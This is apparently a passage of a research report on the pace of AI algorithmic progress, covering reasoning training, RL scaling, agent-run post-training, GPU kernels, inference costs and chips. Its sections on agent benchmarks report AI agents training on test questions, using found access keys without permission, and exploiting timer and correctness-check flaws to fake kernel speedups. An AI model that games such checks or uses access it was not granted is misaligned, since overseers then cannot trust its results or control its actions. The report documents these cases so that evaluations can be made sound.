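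This training produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates o1's compute-equivalent gain from a curve that relates the pretraining computation of OpenAI's models to their test scores. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining computation to match o1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computation.

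A comparison of two Claude models gave gains of between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. These figures are rough because they assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, ignoring other improvements made at the same time.

The gains from reasoning training come from both better training and longer answers. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to each, but the philosopher Toby Ord thinks longer answers account for most of it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning training raised Claude's score by about 6 percentage points for answers of the same length. Letting it write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

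Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined, and improved results by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of overall ability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, a speed-up that began roughly when reasoning models appeared. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that the three measures showing a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

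### How far more practice helps

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time studying how performance grows with this kind of training. They describe it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of answers the model gets right after an amount of computation C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

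Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 2, and C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 52% after 2,000, 57.6% after 4,000 and 59.4% after 8,000. Each doubling adds less than half as many percentage points as the one before, because the model is close to the ceiling.

Training recipes have different performance ceilings. Using higher numerical precision in one layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Most other changes, such as reordering the problems, mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Short runs were misleading for some choices. For example, small batches of problems looked better early on, but larger batches overtook them.

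Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted its performance at 100,000. Forecasts like this could help automated research by letting an agent drop a poor method halfway through a run. But most of their forecasts extrapolated only to double the length of the run so far, a much shorter extrapolation than from a small model to a frontier one.

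Their curves also measure progress on problems similar to those in training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Both models often became more likely to solve a problem on one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This suggests the training partly makes models rely on methods they already have. The average number of distinct approaches Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of its answers after training used an approach that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts before training. On a planning task that Qwen had rarely solved, its success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

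In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes either about 100 times as much computation per answer or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the main chart.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total computation used in training because developers started from a very small amount. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's Grok 4 had apparently reached that point by July 2025. In October 2025, Ord predicted that other developers could make about one more tenfold increase before further scaling required large increases in total computation.

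His forecast is about spending more on similar methods. A training recipe with a higher performance ceiling, or a better starting model, could get more from the same computation. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a larger model outperformed a smaller one despite receiving a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Some developers also had plenty of room to increase post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimated in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining.

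### Why there is no reliable yearly rate

Estimating a yearly rate of progress in post-training requires several years of figures for both performance and computation, and developers publish very little about the computation they use for it. Epoch AI lists only one yearly figure for post-training, a threefold gain estimated by Anthropic, which calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

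Even with more data, the compute-equivalent gain would depend on the chosen performance target. If the old method levels off at 52% and the new one reaches 55%, no amount of extra training with the old method will match the new one, so the gain at 55% has no finite value. At a target of 50%, the compute needed by the same two methods might differ by only a small factor.

The gains from post-training also depend on the starting model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that studies of post-training usually take the pretrained model as given. If a new model learns more from the same reinforcement learning, these studies can't show how much of the gain came from better pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that reinforcement learning can't be measured as an efficiency gain, because it changes what models can do.

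Estimates of progress across all of training are no more certain. Ho guesses that progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has used to reach a given level of ability. Its estimate implies that this requirement halves every two months. This measures how quickly others can catch up with a known ability, not how quickly the frontier advances.

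### Data work by AI agents

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data are the kind that automated researchers could find by experiment. An agent can write a new filter, train one model with it and one without, and keep the filter if the scores improve, without needing a theory of why it works. Automation could therefore speed up data progress a lot, even if people have already found the easiest improvements. The main risk is that the best filter for a small model can be the wrong one for a large model, as Mohri and colleagues found.

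Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way to grade them. Developers buy many of these. Kourabi and Patel say that one kind, a working copy of a website, costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

Coding environments are easier to automate. One pipeline, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 changes that programmers had made to public projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and the pipeline then ran its tests. It kept a task only if the programmer's change fixed at least one failing test and broke no others. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Another system, SWE-smith, makes more tasks by putting bugs into working code. As of January 2026, though, Kourabi and Patel thought AI developers still relied mainly on data made by people.

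Agents can also do the training themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small pretrained model and ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve the model's score on one test. The agents had to find or create the data, choose a method and write the code. The full benchmark pairs four models with seven tests, including mathematics, science, programming and health advice.

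In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 prepared 203,000 programming examples, but training on them timed out after almost six hours. Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples and later tried 30,000. The trained model's score rose from 0 to 37%, for $4.62 in language-model fees.

The table combines results from March with later ones in *TrainExplorer* (2026). The last column shows the share of the gap closed between the untrained models and the developers' own post-trained versions.

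| System | Score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 7.5 | 0% |
| Untrained models, shown examples | 18.1 | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 23.2 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, November | 32.9 | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, November | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, November | 39.0 | 72% |
| Developers' own versions | 51.1 | 100% |

The best score rose by more than two-thirds in eight months. But showing an untrained model a few worked examples closes a quarter of the gap, so part of the agents' gain came from teaching models to answer in the right format.

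Developers and agents each have an advantage when their versions of a model are compared. Developers use thousands of GPU-hours, but they need one model that does everything well, while an agent can train for a single test. That narrower goal helps explain why one agent raised a Gemma model to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

Agents tend to stick with their first idea. TrainExplorer counters this by having one agent choose possible strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers, while others change one part of the training process at a time and record the effect. It switched strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. With the same language model, GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and Claude Code scored 31.7. Organising agents better can therefore improve automated research without a better model.

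Training can also make agents better at post-training other models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that turned published research and existing tests into 281 post-training tasks. They recorded stronger models working on these tasks, kept the successful attempts and trained a smaller Qwen model on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 in the same set-up. Because the smaller model learned from stronger ones, this is a form of distillation and doesn't show that agents can train successors better than themselves.

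Rank and colleagues caught some agents training on the test questions, submitting a finished model downloaded from the internet, and using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The researchers use a language model to look for cheating and give any agent that cheated the untrained model's score. SAT researchers can check every answer exactly, but a higher test score doesn't prove that a model has become more capable. Automated data work therefore needs test questions that the agents can't access.

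### Data as a bottleneck

Forethought asks whether a shortage of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. It distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage, where a shortage of coverage means that the existing data lacks examples of some skills.

The paper argues that the quantity of training data is unlikely to be a serious problem, because better software needs less data as well as less computation, and researchers can reuse the same text in many experiments.

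Data quality is harder to improve. So far, developers have improved data mostly by extracting what people already know, through better filtering, expert demonstrations and copies of real software. An AI system that is better than the best experts can't learn much more that way. It has to make better data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought expects this to be slower but possible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

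The coverage problem arises when AI systems invent new methods. Current models understand the Transformer partly because people have written vast numbers of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A new architecture would start with none of these, and current models need far more examples to learn from than people do. AI systems might therefore be worse at using their own inventions than at using the methods those inventions replaced. They could write their own teaching material, or develop learning methods that need fewer examples, but both take time.

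Forethought argues that these obstacles slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, with a 50% delay they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process.

The argument depends on the delay staying proportional. If the three steps took 50%, 200% and 500% longer, each would last 18 months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Delays could grow like this if answers became harder to check as AI systems moved further beyond human knowledge. Forethought replies that the coverage problem should disappear once AI systems can learn new ideas from a few examples. It says less about why the difficulty of making better data should stay constant.

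Past rates of progress may also be a poor guide to future progress. Forethought accepts that if much of the measured gain came from extracting human knowledge, forecasts based on that gain have been too aggressive. But it adds that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Data could matter more before AI systems take over research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but far less material that shows good research judgement, such as how to choose the next experiment. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't transfer well, developers may need to record researchers at work or build environments for most of the tasks in AI research. Forethought thinks this could significantly delay full automation.

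## GPU kernels, inference and chips

Kernels are the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. Because every chip has a top speed, the limit on how fast kernels can run is easy to calculate, whereas nobody can calculate how much better training data could still get.

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁴ FLOP and uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At full speed, it would take about 28 hours. If it takes 69 hours, it is using 40% of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, a share called its utilisation. Better code for the same arithmetic can then make the run at most 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4).

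Engineers often work hard just to keep utilisation where it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a developer who buys more chips and sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40%, because the chips now have trouble exchanging data. Getting back to 60% makes the run 1.5 times as fast, but utilisation is no higher than before the purchase. Counting the new chips at full value and also counting the 1.5 as algorithmic progress would count the same gain twice. The post gives a guess of about 20-fold for how much this kind of optimisation can gain over a careless first version, and perhaps 3-fold over a version that has had months of work. These gains can't keep multiplying each year on the same hardware.

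### FlashAttention

The best-known kernel improvement in AI made attention faster without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Attention gives each pair of tokens a score, turns each token's scores into weights that add up to one (a step called softmax), and uses the weights to average information from the other tokens.

A text of 8,192 tokens has 67 million pairs of tokens. Older attention kernels wrote a score for every pair to the chip's main memory, read the scores back to calculate the weights, then wrote the weights out and read those back too. At two bytes per number, that moves about 540 megabytes for each attention head, one of many copies of the operation that run in parallel. On an H100, the memory traffic would take about 160 microseconds and the multiplications 34.

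*FlashAttention* (2022) avoids most of this traffic by working through the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast memory. It keeps running totals instead of storing the full table. Suppose a token weights three others in the ratio 2:6:12, and their values are 10, 20 and 30. The first tile covers two of them and leaves a weighted sum of 140 and a total weight of 8. The second tile adds 360 to the sum and 12 to the weight. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25, the same result as using the full table.

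FlashAttention made some training set-ups about three times as fast. Its arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains, but the memory it needs grows only in proportion to the length. Many earlier methods reduced FLOP by approximating attention, but they often saved no time because they ignored memory traffic.

Its inventors also proved that no exact method can make memory traffic grow more slowly for every size of fast memory. That left only constant factors to improve, but those depend on the chip.

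### Why each new chip reopens the work

Chip designers speed up some parts of a chip more than others. Softmax needs one exponential for each score, which a separate unit on the chip calculates. For a typical tile of 128 by 128 scores, each processor on an H100 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the matrix multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials. The two can overlap, so the multiplications determine the total time. Nvidia's newer B200 does the multiplications in 1,024 cycles but is no faster at exponentials, so the two now take the same time.

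*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the kernel for this new balance. It calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on other parts of the chip and skips some rescaling of the running totals. It reached 71% of the B200's peak and ran up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's library.

The balance changed again with the B300, which, according to *Attn-QAT* (2026), doubles the speed of the exponential units and draws 400 watts more power. New number formats also require more work on kernels. Chips of this generation multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but groups of numbers have to share scale factors in a layout that suits the hardware. *FLAMIA* (2026), an attention kernel for training, therefore uses one scale factor for each block of 32 consecutive tokens.

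A kernel that runs at 71% of the chip's peak can become at most 1.41 times as fast without changing its arithmetic, and later gains have been small. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the B200 kernel for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 directions and produced 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, but at most 3.5% faster than a newer release of cuDNN, which had caught up in the meantime. Its best speed was 74% of the chip's peak. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average gain of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, though its kernel was 1.5% slower in one of the four kinds of test.

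The same agent achieved far larger speedups where people had done less tuning. On GatedDeltaNet, a newer alternative to standard attention, its code ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing expert library. The agent also adapted its attention kernel to a common variant in 30 minutes. Kernel work may therefore keep producing gains as long as new chips and model designs arrive, even though the gains on any one pairing of chip and design soon run out.

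### How much a faster part speeds up the whole

A kernel takes up only part of the time in a training run, so speeding it up shortens the whole run by a smaller percentage. Results from AlphaEvolve, which also found a new matrix multiplication scheme, show how large the difference is.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how the system found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces. The new rule made one important kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1%. The relation between those two numbers follows from a short calculation:

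1. Let the whole job take one unit of time, of which the kernel takes a share s.
2. Make the kernel k times as fast. It now takes s/k.
3. The rest of the job still takes 1 − s, so the new total is 1 − s + s/k.
4. The overall gain is the old time divided by the new one, or 1/(1 − s + s/k).

This rule is called Amdahl's law. If k is 1.23 and the new total is 0.99, then s is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel would have made training less than 6% faster.

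AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, any processors it still has free sit idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job by how much processor time and memory the job would leave unused. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The improvement is small, but it applies to almost all of the work, so the overall gain is nearly as large.

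A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million, far more than such a search is likely to cost. But halving the training time would take about 69 successive 1% reductions, each removing work that the earlier ones had left. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google says tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but we can't calculate the overall speedup without knowing that kernel's share of the running time.

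A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and suggested compiler changes that made software take up nearly 9% less space. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose to publish these successes, and the largest gain again came from code outside the most heavily tuned systems. Google gives no figure for the combined effect on its costs.

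### Testing agents on kernels

A program can, within seconds, compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and time both, which makes kernels seem ideal for automated research. However, measuring the speedup fairly has turned out to be harder than expected.

KernelBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well models write faster versions of 250 programs built with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks. The best models of the time matched PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026).

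In February 2025, Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers found that one of its most impressive kernels was slower than the original, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the system's average speedup on KernelBench's sequences of operations as 1.36.

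In CUDA-L1, another 2025 project, the model learned to put calculations on an extra queue that the timer didn't cover, which made its kernels look about 18 times as fast. The developers had to change the timer to wait for every queue.

A few very large gains can make the mean speedup misleading, even when nobody cheats. On one chip, such gains raised the mean speedup of LLM4LLM's kernels to 22x, while the geometric mean was only 2.7x.

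Measured speedups also depend on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let PyTorch use the chip's faster, slightly less precise multiplication mode and checked answers more strictly. GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were on average slower than the PyTorch code. None of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average at any difficulty level.

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, tested whether models run faster with kernels written by AI agents. They took 384 tasks from 47 kinds of model and compared the agents' kernels with those already used in production. Five agents sped up individual kernels by factors of 1.6 to 6.6, but whole models by a factor of at most 1.25.

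Amdahl's law explains some of the difference, since making a quarter of the work 6.6 times as fast makes the whole only 1.27 times as fast. But kernels also failed when they were combined. Only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes, and 37% of the winning kernels for whole layers broke when used with the same agent's smaller kernels. One agent matched or beat another at every level when the kernels ran alone, yet scored only a third as much on whole models.

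*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) scores kernels against the shortest time the hardware could allow, given the arithmetic and the data each task must move. This shows how much speed is left to gain, which a speedup over old code can't show. A score of 0.5 means a kernel is as fast as the starting code, and 1 means it reaches the hardware limit. Across 235 problems, an agent's median score was 0.732. The researchers flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the test.

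*SOLAR* (2026) uses the same kind of limit to estimate the headroom in KernelBench.

| Type of task | Largest possible speedup over plain PyTorch |
|---|---|
| Single operations | 4.3 |
| Sequences of operations | 21.6 |
| Complete older networks | 54.6 |
| Newer published models | 10.2 |

These figures are well above 2.5 because plain PyTorch sends data through main memory after almost every operation, while the limit assumes one combined program that doesn't. They are theoretical limits on test problems, and large training runs already use much better code. The table suggests that agents could most help developers who have never had kernel engineers.

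### Inference

The ceiling of 2.5 applies when the arithmetic stays the same, but a company running a finished model for its users can often also change the amount of arithmetic or data.

A language model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each one. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. For a single user, an H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds per token to read the weights and only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. Companies serve many users together so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them.

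Quantisation stores the numbers with fewer bits. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4 reduces the reading time fourfold, to 1.2 milliseconds, though cutting too far makes the model less accurate. Few bits are then left to remove. FastKernels includes models with about 1.58 bits per weight, enough for three possible values. Going from 4 bits to 1.58 would reduce the reading time by at most another factor of 2.5.

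Using fewer bits doesn't speed up every operation. Attn-QAT tested four-bit multiplication in one part of attention on the B200 and found that, for long texts, the kernel was slower than with 16 bits. The exponentials still took as long as before, and converting the numbers added work.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to save time on a large one:

1. The small model writes a draft of the next four tokens.
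2. The large model checks all four in one pass, so it reads its weights only once.
3. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, and the large model supplies the next token itself.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with 80% probability, one pass yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or about 3.4 tokens. If drafting adds 20% to the time, generation is about 2.8 times as fast. The right checking rule preserves the quality of the large model's output. The method increases total arithmetic because the system discards some drafted tokens. It therefore helps most when the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory.

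Sparse attention reduces the arithmetic. If each token attends to 2,000 earlier tokens instead of 100,000, attention needs a fiftieth of the work. But if attention originally took half the total time, the overall speedup would be only 1.96x, even if choosing the 2,000 tokens took no time.

The simplest way to save compute is to use a smaller model. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as a 70-billion-parameter one, and distillation can keep much of the larger model's quality. Unlike quantisation, distillation has no fixed hardware limit, and each better large model can be distilled into a better small one.

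### How fast inference gets cheaper

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated the combined effect of such changes from the prices that companies charge. Their method has five steps:

1. Multiply the number of tokens a model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. This gives the cost of running the test. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025.
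2. Keep only the models that offered good value, dropping any that an earlier model beat on both price and score.
3. Fit a line that predicts the logarithm of the cost from the score and the date. The effect of the date is the yearly price change for equal performance.
4. Repeat this with open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the computing.
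5. Divide by the yearly improvement in hardware prices.

The table shows how many times cheaper each year it became to reach the same score.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed | 90% range for last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

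The resulting gain is about three times a year, which includes everything except hardware and profit margins, such as better training data. The hardware correction is probably slightly too large, because Gundlach and colleagues treated a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in cost, and so divided by 1.43 instead of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 gives gains of 3.5 and 3.6 times a year.

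The estimate depends much more on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, not just those that offered good value, the hardware-adjusted rates drop to 0.85 for the science questions and 1.9 for the mathematics. A rate below 1 means that the same score became more expensive. Buyers can ignore models that offer poor value, which is a fair reason to leave them out.

Progress also varied with the level of performance. Before any adjustment, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. New abilities seem to get cheaper very quickly at first and then more slowly, much as mixed-integer solvers improve fastest on problems they have only recently become able to solve.

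*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the threefold rate is close to estimates of efficiency progress in pretraining, and treats the agreement as support for both. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers the match a coincidence, because it attributes most of the inference gain to distillation. The second view seems more plausible for small models, since a company can distil a cheap model from an expensive one without finding a cheaper way to train the expensive one. If most of the gain does come from distillation, it would slow once the largest models stopped improving.

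Although a given level of ability has become cheaper to run, the cost of running the top model on each test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the top models were larger and wrote longer answers. On the science questions, roughly half of the measured progress came with higher spending. A laboratory that always uses the newest model for its research may therefore face rising bills.

### Chips

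Hardware improves more slowly than that but has been improving for much longer. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 30% a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Gundlach and colleagues used. Epoch AI estimates that arithmetic per watt has grown by about 40% a year. Nvidia's B200 does 2.25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as its H100 and draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700, so it does 1.6 times as much per watt. Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, so the gain per watt was about 25% a year.

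Part of the improvement comes from arithmetic with fewer bits, which makes hardware gains hard to separate from software gains. If a new chip handles four-bit numbers quickly and engineers then find a way to train with them, the chip and the training method both contribute to the saving. Adding that saving to both the hardware and software totals would count it twice.

The best-known and most disputed attempt to automate chip design is a system, later named AlphaChip, that Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published in *Nature* in 2021. It decides where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory. It places them one at a time and learns from a score based on wire length and how crowded the layout is. The team reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who could take months.

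A group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and published a less favourable comparison in 2023. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, often did as well or better, and so did a commercial design tool. Google's researchers replied that the group hadn't first trained the system on other chips, as the original method requires, and had used half as many GPUs and about a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience for training.

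Both objections are reasonable, and they leave open whether the best older tools could match AlphaChip given the same time and computing power. Google says it has used AlphaChip in several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs, so the layouts are good enough to manufacture. But outsiders can't see those designs, so they can't make the comparison.

More recent work has moved to other stages of design. In 2025 AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices and removed some unnecessary bits. Engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip. The contribution was modest because a tool used later in the design process independently found the same saving. By May 2026 Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly to design its next TPUs and had adopted one of its circuits, which Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called counterintuitive.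 Google didn't say how much faster or cheaper the circuit makes the chip.

AI can also help with chip manufacturing. The company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software, which simulates how light prints patterns on a chip, several times faster.

Even a much better chip design takes a long time to become useful. A new kernel can run on every suitable chip the day it is ready, but a new chip has to go through design, checking, fabrication, packaging, testing and installation, which usually takes years. Fabricating the wafer alone takes months.

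Amdahl's law applies to this delay too. Suppose a new chip takes 30 months, of which 18 are design and 12 are manufacturing and testing. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall to just under 14 months, and it would still be 12 if design took no time. A mistake found only in the finished silicon can add another round of fabrication, so better checking before production might save as much time as faster design.

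The benefit then spreads only as fast as companies buy the chips. If a new chip does twice as much work as an old one, and a company replaces a fifth of its chips in a year, its computing capacity rises by 20%.

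## What a doubling of research effort buys

Linear programming algorithms have improved by about 12% a year since 2001 and language models by perhaps 180%. These rates are not adjusted for how many people did the work. If AI systems take over research, effort could grow much faster than it has in either field, so it matters how much improvement each doubling of effort brings.

### The Jones law

Economists often relate effort to progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies:

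(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ

- A is efficiency, such as a solver's speed on a fixed machine, and (1/A) dA/dt is its growth rate.
- E is the research effort at a given moment, such as the number of researchers.
- λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
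- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given effort can produce halves each time efficiency doubles.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The returns to research effort, r, follow from this law in four steps:

1. Suppose efficiency grows at a steady rate g_A and effort at a steady rate g_E.
2. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too.
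3. On the right, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β × g_A, while E^λ grows at the rate λ × g_E. They cancel only if β × g_A = λ × g_E.
4. Therefore g_A / g_E = λ/β, and this ratio is r.

In a field that grows steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

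A slow field can have a higher r than a fast one. The effort figures in this table are invented.

| | Slow field | Fast field |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 12% | 180% |
| Yearly growth in effort | 5% | 200% |
| Efficiency doubles every | 6.1 years | 8.1 months |
| Effort doubles every | 14.2 years | 7.6 months |
| r | 2.3 | 0.94 |

The slow field gets more from each doubling of effort, but its effort takes 14 years to double. If effort in the fast field also grew by only 5% a year, its progress would eventually fall below 5% a year.

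### Computer chess

The best data on effort come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and publish the results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measures effort by the number of tests per day, on the advice of a major contributor to the project. It measures efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into computing time. A gain of about 99 Elo points counts as one doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's speed would have raised its playing strength by the same amount.

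Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the Jones law to 255 measurements of efficiency gives an r of only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% range of roughly 0.53 to 1.12, which includes 1.

Dividing one growth rate by the other works best when both are steady, and Stockfish's probably weren't. With the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), a 23% yearly rise in testing would support growth of only about 19% a year in the long run. Progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

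If testing had no effect on progress, a link as strong as the one in the data would appear only about 0.4% of the time. But the link could also arise because developers run more tests when they have promising ideas to try.

### Four fields with one growth rate each

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only each field's average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. They started from a wide range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it to fit the growth rates.

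| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers improved more slowly than computer vision but have a much higher r. The published ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 9% a year for SAT solvers and about 90% a year for computer vision.

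All four medians are above 1, but each is based on a single growth rate, so nobody can test whether the Jones law fits these fields. The intervals are also very wide. If the law held and AI systems brought the cumulative effort on linear programming to ten times its present level, efficiency would rise 12-fold at the median value of r, with an interval from 1.8-fold to about 1,200-fold.

Only the SAT interval lies entirely above 1, and the growth rate used to calculate it is doubtful. Erdil and colleagues assumed that SAT algorithms improved as fast as hardware, and that hardware doubles in speed every two years, or 41% a year. If SAT algorithms instead improved by 16% a year, the rate Koch and colleagues measured for hardware, dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 1.8 instead of 4.2. If they improved by 5% a year, the low end of Grace's range for SAT contests, r is about 0.6.

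The count of authors is just as uncertain. In a new field, a narrow count starts from a low base and grows quickly, so it gives a lower estimate of r than a broader count, which usually grows more slowly. Erdil and colleagues had no good way to tell which count was right.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the most weight to Stockfish, because its data are the best.

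### Newer estimates and the wider economy

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest is 1.89, for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two areas include 1.

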